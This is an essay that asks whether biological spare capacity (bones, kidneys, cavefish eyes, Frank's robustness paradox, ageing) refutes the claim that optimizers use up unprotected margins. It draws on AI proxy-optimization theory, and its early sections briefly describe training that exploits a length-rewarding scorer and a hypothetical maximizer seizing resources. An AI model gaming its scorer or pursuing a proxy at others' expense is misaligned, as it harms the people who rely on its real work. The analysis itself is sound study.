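# Disanalogies between natural selection and engineered or learned optimization

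## The claim that optimizers use up unprotected margins, and the objection from biology

Natural selection, competition between firms and the training of AI systems all change a system repeatedly, and the changes that raise some score tend to last. Some writers on AI and on infrastructure therefore warn that a process that is good at raising a score will use up whatever spare capacity the score leaves out. Living things seem to be a counterexample, because natural selection has shaped them for billions of years and they still carry plenty of capacity that they rarely use. Whether this defeats the warning depends on how natural selection differs from the optimization that people design or that machine-learning systems undergo.

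Most people have two kidneys and can live with one. The second takes energy to grow and carry, and its owner may never need it unless injury or disease destroys the other. An electricity company may likewise keep an idle high-voltage transformer in case a working one fails. A cost-cutting program based only on yearly expenses would sell the spare transformer, but people still have the second kidney. In *Hormesis Is Redundancy* (2012), Nassim Taleb contrasts nature, which builds with spare parts such as the second kidney, with human designs, which tend to be overoptimized. In a passage reprinted in *Building a Black Swan-robust society*, he adds that economists in charge of nature would have people sell their own kidneys and share a central one.

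A *margin* is capacity beyond what ordinary conditions require. It takes resources to maintain and helps only when conditions are bad. The kidney and the transformer are both examples. Engineers often express a margin as a *safety factor*, the capacity divided by the largest normal load. A cable that snaps at three tonnes and normally carries at most one has a safety factor of 3.

An *optimizer* is any process that repeatedly changes a system in ways that raise some score, whether or not anyone intends it. Its *objective* is the score that determines which variants are kept. In natural selection, the objective is fitness, roughly the expected contribution of a heritable type to later generations. Here "objective" describes what spreads and doesn't imply a goal. A *protected margin* is one whose loss lowers the optimizer's actual objective, even after counting any gain from the resources freed.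 The *margin claim* is that capable optimizers use up every margin their objectives leave unprotected.

"Capable" also needs a definition. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a target, an initial probability distribution over states of the world, and an amount of optimizing power. With no power, the distribution stays the same. As power grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states where the target is close to its maximum. Both blind processes and planners can fit this definition. But the strong results concern the limit, and real processes stop short of it, so a margin can survive because optimization has not been strong enough or lasted long enough to remove it.

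### How selection, firms and training change a system

Animals in a population differ, partly for heritable reasons. Heritable types that leave more descendants make up a larger share of the next generation, while mutation and recombination keep supplying new variants. Suppose a mutation shrinks the kidneys a little, and its carriers use the saved energy to produce slightly more offspring. The type spreads if the smaller reserve rarely kills its carriers, and dwindles if it kills them often enough to outweigh the extra offspring. This selection happens only through the number of descendants each type leaves, without any individual redesigning its kidneys or anyone comparing the two designs.

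A firm can change much faster because no one has to wait for a mutation. A manager can propose selling the spare transformer, check the proposal against a budget or a profit target, and complete the sale that week. If the figures improve, the change stays, and other managers may copy it. There is also a slower process, in which firms that lose enough money close and competitors take over their customers. The two processes select for different things, so a decision can improve the manager's yearly figure while endangering the firm's survival.

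A training run usually changes a single system. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The training program runs the network, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should raise the score, then repeats this many times. Developers can also raise a score by picking the best of several outputs or by rewriting a finished model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Weight updates can make the answers longer, picking among outputs can favour the wordy ones, and a rewritten prompt can ask for elaboration. Each method can exploit the flaw in the scorer without any understanding of it, as long as the method can produce the behaviour and favour it.

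### Russell's sentence and a model of it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the general idea behind the margin claim in an often-repeated passage of *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. For a margin, the extreme value to worry about is zero. The margin claim needs more support than Russell's sentence, because it covers every case and he wrote only "often".

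Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model that partly supports this claim. The state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person values having more of each when the others are unchanged. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so the person cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Formally, a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

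If this process settles on some state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed part of the shared resource on a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. Rohin Shah, commenting on the model in the Alignment Newsletter, linked it to Russell's sentence and described the same mechanism, in which the system takes the resources that supported the forgotten attribute and uses them elsewhere.

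Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives a two-attribute case that is easy to work through. Neth's attributes are happiness and beauty, but the numbers serve equally well for ordinary output $x$ and a safety margin $y$. Neither can fall below zero, the true value of a state is $x + y$, and the shared constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible state splits the resource evenly, with $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a total of about 6.64. If the proxy is $x$ alone and the optimizer starts from $x = y = 3$, it could take the following route.

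| Margin *y* | Output *x* | True value *x + y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the constraint has some slack, so output can rise without reducing the margin, and the true value rises too. Someone watching these early steps would see only improvement. Once the slack is gone, every further gain in output reduces the margin. Giving up the last unit of margin adds only about 0.08 to output, but the optimizer still does it because the proxy gives margin no weight.

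Losing a margin is not always harmful, however. If the same optimizer starts from $x = y = 2$, with a true value of 4, it ends at the same corner with a true value of 4.25. The loss is limited because the margin cannot fall below zero. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some unlisted attribute must start above its floor, and every feasible state that puts it at its floor must be worse than the starting state. Where this condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not. When a cost-cutter and an engineer argue over the spare transformer, they are in effect arguing over whether Actual Balance holds for their grid.

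Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. They assume, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Optimization then drives true value below any given level, provided the minimum value of an unlisted attribute is low enough. Neth objects that this assumption excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and that proxies can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The stronger theorem matters less for margins, because spare capacity cannot fall below zero and the simpler result already shows that optimization drives it there.

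Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the recommender optimizes this proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. The paper offers two remedies. The machine can hold all unlisted attributes constant, which is hard without a full list of them, or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals as the situation changes.

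Adding the margin to the list may not be enough. Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their example is an automated restaurant manager whose objective counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both still reach their maximum where customers are not satisfied at all, because cheap ingredients buy so many meals. A firm that enters the spare transformer in its accounts at a tenth of its real value has a similar problem. The margin is therefore protected only if losing it lowers the score on balance.

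The outcome also depends on how capable the optimizer is. In the model from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the optimizer's capability is tightly limited, maximizing even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo. So a margin's survival under a weak optimizer is poor evidence that it would survive a strong one.

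### Two general objections

An optimizer may leave some variables alone because changing them gains nothing. The proof above assumes that lowering an unlisted attribute always frees something useful. If grey paint and green paint cost the same, a cost-cutting program gains nothing by changing the transformer's colour. This is a fair limit on Russell's sentence, but it gives margins little protection, since keeping a margin by definition uses resources. It does show that the saving has to count toward the optimizer's score. If another department pays for the yard and would keep the proceeds of a sale, the manager gains nothing by selling the transformer, and it may stay there for decades.

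A variant of this objection is that a machine with a modest target, such as making 15 widgets rather than as many as possible, could seemingly leave everything else alone. But equipment breaks and deliveries arrive late, so output varies. If the objective penalizes the squared distance from 15, the expected penalty is the squared difference between average output and 15, plus the variance of output. Driving that variance towards zero can require stockpiles, backup equipment and control over suppliers. Such an optimizer would keep large margins of its own and might use up other people's to get them.

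Uncertainty is a better reason for restraint. The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that Russell's conclusion holds only for an optimizer that knows its environment perfectly. A very intelligent machine that wants paperclips still faces unknown physics and perhaps unknown rivals, so it should avoid irreversible steps, gather knowledge, and make paperclips only from resources it is sure it can spare. When a commenter replied that Russell's claim follows from optimization theory, the author answered that textbook optimization lets a variable take any value at any time, but in the real world there are some states an optimizer cannot return from.

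That is right, and it means an optimizer can keep reserves without anyone ordering it to. But these reserves are for making paperclips. Losing them would lower the expected number of paperclips, so they are protected margins, and the claim is only about unprotected ones. The essay concedes that caution probably does not improve humanity's chances, since the machine could store human DNA and regard killing everyone as reversible. Commenters added that the search for knowledge can require extreme steps, such as seizing a good part of Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and that a reckless competitor may beat a cautious optimizer before the caution brings any benefit. The point about competitors also applies wherever rivals race on a short-term score, including in markets.

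### The objection from biology

The objection from biology has three premises: natural selection is a capable optimizer, organisms carry margins that consume resources, and nothing in the objective of natural selection protects those margins. If all three are true, a capable optimizer has left unprotected margins in place for a very long time, and the claim that optimizers use them up is false.

In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024), the plant biologist Olivier Hamant argues that organisms are full of slack, and that plants are robust because they are inefficient. Their photosynthesis captures less than 2% of the solar energy they receive. They carry families of near-duplicate genes and more leaves than they strictly need. Many of their internal processes are random or slow, and their regulatory networks contain circuits in which one signal both promotes and suppresses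 the same response. Hamant holds that these apparent defects let plants cope with disturbance, and that neither an organism nor an ecosystem can be both highly robust and highly efficient.

The essay is short and presents no new data, and its list mixes different things. Duplicate genes and additional leaves look like margins, but unused sunlight does not, because a plant in trouble cannot draw on light it failed to capture earlier. Low yield might reflect the chemistry that plants inherited, or a lack of mutations that would improve it, and in either case it would not be evidence of what selection does with spare capacity. Random or slow processes may be margins, but someone would have to show that each one has a drawback for the plant and helps it under stress.

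Hamant's support for the objection is also complicated by his denial that evolution is an optimizing force at all. On his reading, Darwin modelled natural selection on the breeding of crops and animals, and biologists then attributed the breeder's goals to a process that has none. The margin claim concerns only optimizers, so biology could not be a counterexample if selection were not one. Lacking a goal does not quite rule selection out, though, because an optimizer in the broad sense needs only repeated changes that raise a score, and selection can raise fitness without aiming at anything. Hamant's further claim that plants are not perfectly adapted is a stronger challenge to the objection, because where selection is weak, a surviving margin may be one that selection has not yet reached.

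The premise that nothing protects these margins is weaker, and Hamant's own account helps to undermine it. He describes evolution as the product of stress tests that select for fitness. If droughts and infections kill the plants that lack reserves, then reserves raise fitness and selection protects them, so the margin claim predicts that they will survive.

A real counterexample must therefore meet four conditions. Keeping the margin must have some disadvantage, or removing it would gain nothing. Available variation must be able to remove it. If no heritable variant produces a plant with fewer spare leaves and no other defects, selection has nothing to favour. Selection must not protect the margin by rewarding organisms that keep it. Finally, organisms must still keep the margin after selection has had long enough to act. The same conditions apply to a firm or a training run, where a manager's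 proposals or changes in the weights take the place of mutations.

Protection is the hardest of these to establish. The evidence for it has to come from something other than the margin's survival. Otherwise, a defender of the margin claim could always answer that a surviving margin must have been protected somehow, or selection would have removed it, and the claim could never be shown false. The clearest evidence comes from populations in which the danger has changed. If a reserve persists because it prevents deaths from some hazard, then a population that has lived without the hazard for many generations should be losing the reserve, as long as keeping it still reduces fitness in other ways.

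## Where organisms keep spare capacity and where they lose it

When the New York physician Samuel Meltzer lectured on "factors of safety" in animals in 1906, several of his contemporaries thought that bodies had no spare capacity, because "nature is economical and wastes neither material nor energy". Their view was roughly the margin claim without its exception for protected margins. Hicks and Wang, in *Safety factors as a 'design' principle of animal form and function*, describe how Meltzer answered them with examples such as the heart and the diaphragm, whose power far exceeds what normal life requires. Later measurements support him, although most of the reserves are modest.

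### How large the reserves are

The physiologist Jared Diamond, who extended the study of safety factors from skeletons to digestion and metabolism, put most biological safety factors between about 1.2 and 10. These figures are not all comparable, because biologists calculate them in different ways. For a bone, they divide its strength by the largest normal load, as engineers do. For an enzyme, they usually divide its maximum rate by its normal rate, which makes the reserve look larger because the normal rate is lower than the rate at peak demand.

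Limb bones are among the best-studied cases of spare capacity. *Biomechanics of mammalian terrestrial locomotion* (Biewener, 1990) reports that the peak stress on mammal skeletons during movement is 25 to 50% of the stress that would break them, which gives a safety factor between 2 and 4. This holds for animals of very different sizes, even though stress would rise with size if animals kept the same proportions. An animal doubled in every dimension would weigh eight times as much, but its bones would have only four times the cross-section, so the stress on them would double.

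Large animals do not seem to have stronger bone than small ones. Biewener (1982) measured the bending strength of whole limb bones from small mammals and two-legged birds, and compared the results with published figures for horses and cattle-like animals. Bone from the small animals failed at about 233 meganewtons per square metre and bone from the large ones at about 200, a difference that was not statistically significant. So either small animals had far more strength than they needed, or large animals moved in ways that kept the stress down. Later work favours the second explanation. Between 0.1 and 300 kilograms, larger mammals stand with straighter legs, so their muscles need less force to support each kilogram of body mass. Above that size, mammals have disproportionately thick bones and are less athletic.

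This is some evidence that selection maintains the ratio itself. If strong bones were only a by-product of how skeletons grow, there would be no obvious reason for posture, bone shape and behaviour to change with size in ways that keep the safety factor about the same.

Some tendons have much less spare capacity. Biewener (2005), in *Biomechanical consequences of scaling*, explains that tendons that save energy by stretching and recoiling must work under high stress, which reduces their safety factor. Safety factors also depend on how failure is defined. Most calculations use the stress at which a structure breaks, but Biewener notes that permanent deformation is a more likely limit, and that damage from repeated loading lowers the safety factor further. A bone with a calculated safety factor of 3 may have a somewhat lower one in an animal that runs every day.

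Physiologists have also measured reserves in the small intestines of mice. Using a preparation of intact intestine, they measured the maximum rates of sucrase, an enzyme that splits table sugar, and of the transporter that carries the resulting glucose into the cells of the gut. They compared these capacities with the load, the amount of sugar the mice were eating, which they varied by changing the diet and by studying nursing mothers, which need more energy. Both capacities grew with the load but didn't keep up with it, so the safety factors (capacity divided by load) fell from about 2.7 at low loads to 1.0 at high loads, where no reserve remained.

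The enzyme and the transporter also stayed roughly matched, except in mice on a diet without carbohydrates. This makes sense because extra transporter capacity is useless if the enzyme can't supply more glucose. The adjustments happened within the lives of individual mice, so they are not evolution. But an animal that can build capacity when needed has less reason to carry a large reserve all the time.

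Some reserves inside cells are much bigger. Proteasomes are large protein assemblies that break down other proteins, including damaged ones. According to *Protein Stability Buffers the Cost of Translation Attenuation following eIF2α Phosphorylation*, only about 20% of them are at work in unstressed cells, so as many as 80% may be idle. The most extreme figure, reported in *Quantifying Global Tolerance of Biochemical Systems*, comes from the heart muscle of rainbow trout. Even during exercise, the capacity of hexokinase, an enzyme that starts the breakdown of glucose, is more than a thousand times what the muscle uses.

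### Why a reserve stops growing

The usual explanation weighs the benefit of a larger reserve against its cost. Loads vary from one occasion to another, and strength varies from one animal to another. Failure happens when an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak animal. Diamond and the zoologist R. McNeill Alexander pictured load and capacity as two bell curves, with failures in the zone where they overlap. If the two vary independently, the probability of failure is

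$$P(\text{failure}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\bar{C}-\bar{L}}{\sqrt{s_C^2+s_L^2}}\right),$$

where $\bar{C}$ and $\bar{L}$ are the average capacity and load, $s_C$ and $s_L$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the standard deviations of load and capacity are each 20% of their averages, and each animal faces one serious test in its life. With an average capacity twice the average load, about 13 animals in 1,000 fail the test. At three times the load, fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail, and at four times, about 1 in 7,000. Going from two to three therefore saves about 12 lives per 1,000, while going from three to four saves less than one. If each step reduced an animal's expected offspring by half a percent, selection would favor the first step but not the second. Selection can therefore fully protect a reserve up to a certain size without protecting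 any capacity beyond it.

On this account, reserves should be larger when loads or strengths vary more and when failure does more harm, and smaller when they take more resources to maintain. Diamond argued that excess capacity must carry a penalty. Many capacities vary by 20% or less among wild animals of the same species, which suggests selection against individuals far above the average as well as those far below it. In the mouse intestine, the likely penalties are the energy needed to make the proteins and the limited space they take up on the cell membrane.

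The explanation can fit almost any safety factor if a biologist can choose the size of the disadvantages afterwards. It is more convincing when someone predicts a difference between populations in advance. Lowell (1985), in *Selection for increased safety factors of biological structures as environmental unpredictability increases*, did this with limpets, shellfish that cling to rocks on the shore. Because ordinary safety factors are hard to measure, Lowell divided the average strength of the shells by the greatest prying force they could meet. Comparisons of limpets from different environments supported the prediction that safety factors are higher where the forces on the animals vary more.

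Trees also face a trade-off, since wood that strengthens a trunk against storms uses resources that could have gone into seeds. In *Investing for survival of rare severe stresses in heterogeneous environments*, Cohen and Mangel model how much a tree should invest in strength. The answer depends on the pattern of storms, how much reproduction the tree loses, and its risk of dying from something else. A tree that disease will probably kill before a severe storm does gains less from a stronger trunk.

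### Capacity that only looks spare

A structure may be larger than one job requires because it has another job, which Diamond gave as a general reason for apparent excess. Biewener found that tendons under low stress have large safety factors, which suggests that their main requirement is stiffness. A thinner tendon might be strong enough, but it would stretch more, and the muscle would have to take up the slack every time it moved the limb. Stiffness may also matter more than strength for the bones of very small mammals.

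Observers can also miss the occasions when an organism needs its reserve. Biologists who filmed reef fishes in the Indian Ocean found that body shape was a poor guide to how the fishes normally swam. But they filmed no encounters with predators, when speed and manoeuvrability would matter most. Similarly, bacteria carry spare ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. These slow growth while food is poor but allow rapid growth when richer food arrives, so someone who watched the bacteria only while food was poor would think the spare ribosomes were useless.

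Finally, excess capacity may be a side effect of something else. *Quantifying Global Tolerance of Biochemical Systems* discusses evidence that large tolerances in metabolic pathways can arise because cells need those pathways to perform well under ordinary conditions, without any selection for a reserve. Development could also produce excess capacity as a side effect. Vertebrate embryos form many organs in pairs, so the second kidney may exist partly because bodies grow on two sides. It could still be useful, but its existence would be weaker evidence that selection favored a spare.

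### When the need disappears

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, and they develop scurvy if their food lacks it. Nesse, Labov and Madhavan (2025), in *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems*, attribute the loss to random mutations that disabled a necessary gene millions of years ago, when our ancestors ate so much fruit that they didn't need it. For those ancestors, the ability to make the vitamin was spare capacity that would have helped if fruit ran short. As long as it didn't, individuals with a broken gene did as well as anyone else.

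Nesse and colleagues explain the loss of vitamin C synthesis without assuming that it saved resources. Mutations constantly damage genes. Selection normally removes the damaged copies, but when it stops doing so, one can eventually become universal by chance. The vitamin C case is therefore good evidence that margins can disappear once selection no longer maintains them, but weak evidence that an optimizer *used up* the margin, because the explanation doesn't require the loss to have raised fitness.

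The two processes are easier to tell apart in cavefish. The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has surface populations with working eyes and cave populations that have lost them. In permanent darkness, an eye is useful only if the fish returns to the light, and it takes a lot of energy to maintain and use. Vision accounts for about 15% of resting energy use in a one-gram fish and about 5% in larger fish.

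Geneticists crossed cave fish with surface fish and looked for the regions of the genome that affect eye size and pigment cells. The variants from cave fish consistently made eyes smaller, as one would expect if selection favoured their reduction. If eyes had decayed through mutation alone, some of these variants should have made them slightly larger. For pigment cells, the effects went in both directions, which fits decay by chance. So the fish appear to have lost their eyes mainly through selection and their colour mainly through drift.

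Saving energy may not be the only reason cave fish lost their eyes. A developmental signal that shrinks the eyes of cave fish embryos also gives them more taste buds, which help the fish find food in the dark, so selection for better taste could also have shrunk the eyes. Either way, the loss of eyes came with a gain in fitness. This is the closest match in biology to the cost-cutter who sells the spare transformer, and it suggests that selection can remove a margin that takes a lot of energy to maintain when the reason for keeping it has gone.

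It would be useful to observe how spare capacity evolves as danger changes. People have removed many of the sharks and other predators from coral reefs, so reef fishes may no longer gain much from their reserve of speed. If maintaining that reserve reduces their survival or reproduction in other ways, and the predators stay away, later generations should have less of it.

### Frank's paradox of robustness

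Organisms can also lose spare capacity while the danger it guards against remains, because something else now protects them from that danger. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank uses eyeglasses as an example. Glasses reduce the harm of poor eyesight, so over many generations natural eyesight may get worse, even if people wearing glasses see better than before. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, calls this pattern the paradox of robustness. When a new buffer protects an organism from the failure of some part, that part's performance matters less, so selection favours a version that performs worse but uses fewer resources. Once the part has declined, the organism depends on the buffer.

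Frank's main model concerns a receptor, a protein that sends a signal when the right molecule binds to it. Similar but wrong molecules bind too, though they fall off sooner. Right molecules come off at rate 1 and wrong ones at rate $1+\delta$, so a larger $\delta$ means the receptor discriminates better. The receptor sends its signal only after a molecule has stayed attached for time $\tau$. The probability of a signal is then $e^{-\tau}$ for a right molecule and $e^{-(1+\delta)\tau}$ for a wrong one.

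A longer delay acts as a buffer, because it filters out proportionally more false signals than correct ones. But it loses some correct signals as well. Better discrimination also has a price, which Frank represents by the factor $e^{-c\delta}$. A further number, $b$, measures how common and harmful the wrong molecules are. A simple way to combine these terms is to give the organism a fitness of

$$w = e^{-c\delta}\left(e^{-\tau} - b\,e^{-(1+\delta)\tau}\right).$$

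With $c = 0.5$, this version gives the following results when selection finds the best values available. The last column gives the value of $b$ at which the harm from false signals would cancel the benefit from correct ones, leaving a fitness of zero.

| Situation | Delay *τ* | Discrimination *δ* | Fitness *w* | Danger *b* that brings fitness to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger (*b* = 1), both can evolve | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.155 | 2.3 |
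| High danger (*b* = 10), delay stays fixed | 0.64 | 4.87 | 0.026 | 23 |
| High danger (*b* = 10), both can evolve | 1.34 | 2.69 | 0.050 | 37 |

Suppose the danger has risen to 10 and only the receptor has evolved in response. Its discrimination has reached 4.87, which takes considerable resources to maintain. If the delay then becomes free to evolve, it roughly doubles, discrimination falls to 2.69, and fitness almost doubles. Selection makes the receptor worse because a mediocre receptor with a long delay gives higher fitness than an excellent one with a short delay.

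The decline that Frank calls *maladaptation* is relative to the receptor that would have evolved without the extra buffering, and the receptor can still improve over time. If the delay and the receptor evolve together as the danger rises from 1 to 10, discrimination rises from 1.29 to 2.69, which is less than it would have risen if the receptor had evolved alone.

The last column shows how the margin of the whole system changes. With the delay fixed, the system could survive 2.3 times the danger it normally faces. With both traits free to evolve, it could survive 3.7 times the normal danger, even though the receptor is worse. But the receptor is now adequate only with the longer delay. If something shortened the delay to its old value, the receptor could tolerate a danger of only about 5.6, and the normal danger is 10.

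So a biologist can't tell how safe an organism is by measuring one part. Alexander pointed out that the strength of the attached muscle restricts the load on energy-saving tendons, which look dangerously close to their limits when measured alone. A gain in fitness also doesn't guarantee a larger total margin, though it happens to bring one in this example. If a part came to need fewer resources, the organism could use everything it saved to have more offspring.

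Two processes can make a buffered part decline. Selection may favour a design that uses fewer resources, or mutations may accumulate because they now do less damage. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) expects the first to matter more because mutation is usually a weak force. The second has a better-known molecular example in Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. Some variants that would misfold without Hsp90 work about as well as the normal versions when it is present, so they can build up in a population even though they save the organism no resources. Removing Hsp90 would then expose the accumulated faults, so the cell has become dependent on a protein it could once have managed without (Frank 2023).

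Frank thinks the logic is so simple that it must be true, but admits convincing biological examples are hard to find. A researcher would have to show when a new buffer appeared and trace the later decline of the parts beneath it. Cancer would be a natural place to look because an extra mechanism that made damaged cells kill themselves would reduce the harm from losing a brake on cell division. The best example Frank could find comes from computing. Once engineers began spreading partly duplicated data across many disks, one broken disk no longer destroyed anything important, so they could buy cheaper disks that failed more often. This example supports the economic reasoning, but people made those choices, so it can't show how common the pattern is in evolution.

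### Applying the four conditions

The table checks each case against the four conditions for a counterexample to the margin claim.

| Margin | Costly to keep? | Can variation remove it? | Unprotected? | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of mammal limb bones | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Strength of limpet shells | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Sugar-handling capacity in mice | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes, except at high loads |
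| Idle proteasomes and ribosomes | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Second human kidney | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| Hexokinase in trout hearts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Ability to make vitamin C | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, while fruit was plentiful | No |
| Eyes of cavefish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receptor performance beyond what a buffered system needs, in Frank's model | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes | No |

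None of them passes. The evidence of protection is strongest for limpets, because their reserves differ with the variability of the forces they face. It is more indirect for bones, and for mice it rests largely on the close match between capacity and load. It is least certain for the idle proteasomes. *Protein Stability Buffers the Cost of Translation Attenuation following eIF2α Phosphorylation* plausibly presents spare protein capacity as a buffer against sudden change, but finding most proteasomes idle in comfortable conditions doesn't by itself establish that they are worth keeping for bad ones.

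The second kidney is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Some people are born with only one, but they often have other abnormalities of the urinary or reproductive organs. A heritable variant that removed one kidney and did nothing else may never have arisen. Even if one had, selection would protect the spare kidney if it kept injured or sick people alive long enough to have more children.

Trout hexokinase is the most promising candidate for a counterexample, because a reserve of more than a thousandfold is hard to explain as protection against occasional higher demand. But the enzyme might take so little energy and material to make that the saving from making less is too small for selection to act on, or a high capacity might help the heart respond smoothly under ordinary conditions. To test these explanations, researchers would need to breed fish with less hexokinase and see whether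 they grow or reproduce better in normal water, and whether they do any worse when food, oxygen or temperature changes. If the fish did better in ordinary conditions and no worse in difficult ones, hexokinase would be a real counterexample.

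## Whether natural selection counts survival

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, so survival matters only through the reproduction it allows. A young animal that has yet to breed therefore gets a lot of protection, while an old one gets very little and a whole population may get none. Still, most of the reserves that biologists have measured in bones, shells and guts seem to last because they keep animals alive, which suggests that survival affects natural selection in a way that it doesn't affect a cost-cutting budget.

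### Survival and reproduction in the score

In everyday English a fit animal is a strong and healthy one, and early biologists used the word in much the same way. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, explains why they widened it. Selection acts on how many offspring an adult has as well as on whether an egg ever becomes an adult. If $p$ is the probability that an egg reaches adulthood and $e$ is the expected number of offspring of an adult, then in the simplest case fitness is

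$$w = p \times e.$$

A trait that guarantees survival but makes its carrier sterile has a fitness of zero. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* retells a classroom fable about a mighty lion who rules his pride into old age but is sterile. A weaker male mates in secret, and perhaps dies young because of it, but his genes persist.

Under this formula, a loss of offspring can outweigh a gain in survival. Suppose half of all eggs become adults and each adult has four offspring, so that $w = 2$. A thicker skeleton raises survival to 52%, but growing it reduces the adult's offspring by 5%, to 3.8. Fitness falls to about 1.98. Selection then favours the thinner skeleton, although more of its carriers die before adulthood. So evidence that a reserve of strength saves lives isn't enough to show that selection maintains it.

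Measuring fitness sometimes requires counting descendants beyond one generation. Sober describes two mothers with ten offspring each, one with five sons and five daughters and the other with only daughters. They may have different numbers of grandchildren, depending on which sex is scarce. Care for grandchildren could also raise fitness, so selection may give some protection to a reserve that keeps an animal alive after its last birth if the animal still helps its family.

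The role of survival also depends on whether the survivor is a gene, a cell, an organism or a group. A gene can last for millions of years through its copies, while every body that carries it dies. Infected or damaged cells often kill themselves, which benefits the organism. According to *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, strong enough selection among families or populations can apparently establish traits that make whole organisms die for the benefit of others. The survival of a population or species affects a trait's spread only if groups that keep the trait outlast or replace groups that lose it.

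Some theorists have tried to include long-run survival in the definition of fitness. The geneticist J. M. Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of leaving descendants in the very distant future, and suggested 100 million years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a more recent proposal by Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey, who measure fitness by the growth of an individual's possible lines of descent as time goes to infinity. Under their definition, fitness is zero if every possible line eventually dies out, however fast the type spread at first.

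Sober sees no need to choose between short-term and long-term fitness, since long-term fitness only summarizes short-term fitness over many generations. In one of his examples, carriers of trait A leave more offspring than carriers of trait B until a certain date, then fewer, and finally none. B has the higher long-term fitness. But if both traits occur in one population and A replaces B before that date, B has no carriers left when its advantage would have begun. A long-term definition of fitness describes this outcome correctly, but using that definition does not stop A from replacing B.

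### Why bodies fall apart

In many species, animals become less fertile and more likely to die as they age. This is odd if selection protects survival, because a body that can build itself from a single cell should be able to repair itself. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (Giaimo, 2021) reconstructs an explanation that the biologist Peter Medawar proposed in the 1940s and 1950s. Medawar imagined a stock of test tubes that never deteriorate. They break by accident at a constant rate, and new tubes replace them. An old tube has the same prospects as a new one, but there are fewer old tubes because they have had more time to break. A hereditary fault that appears late in life would therefore affect few tubes and have little effect on which tubes the future stock descends from.

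William Hamilton gave the idea a mathematical form in 1966. Let $l(x)$ be the fraction of newborns still alive at age $x$, $b(x)$ the birth rate at that age, $r$ the population's growth rate and $T$ the generation time. A small rise in the death rate around age $a$ lowers the growth rate of the type that carries it in proportion to

$$W(a) = \frac{1}{T}\int_a^\infty l(x)\,b(x)\,e^{-rx}\,dx.$$

The integral is a newborn's expected reproduction from age $a$ onwards. The factor $e^{-rx}$ discounts later births, because in a growing population a later offspring is a smaller share of the population. Once breeding has begun, $W(a)$ can only fall as $a$ rises.

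The table describes a hypothetical animal that doesn't age. It has an 80% chance of surviving each year, first breeds at age two, and stays equally fertile for life. For each age, the table gives the weight of a death just before breeding, relative to one just before the first breeding season.

| Age | Newborns still alive | Weight of a death, stable population | Weight of a death, population growing 5% a year |
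|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 51% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 17% | 11% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A 20-year-old in this population can expect as many further offspring as a two-year-old, so a reserve that saved its life would preserve just as many expected offspring. But in the stable population, a death at 20 has less than 2% of the weight in selection of a death at two, because so few newborns survive to 20.

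Mutations that do harm only at such ages can build up because selection hardly opposes them. *Senescence* uses the term "selection shadow" for this part of life. The evolutionary biologist George Williams added a process in which selection favors a gene that does harm late in life because it helps earlier on. In the stable population above, suppose a variant makes the kidneys fail in every carrier that reaches 15. This reduces expected reproduction by 5.5%, so the variant spreads if it also raises reproduction before that age by 6%. If the kidneys fail at 20 instead, a gain of 2% is enough.

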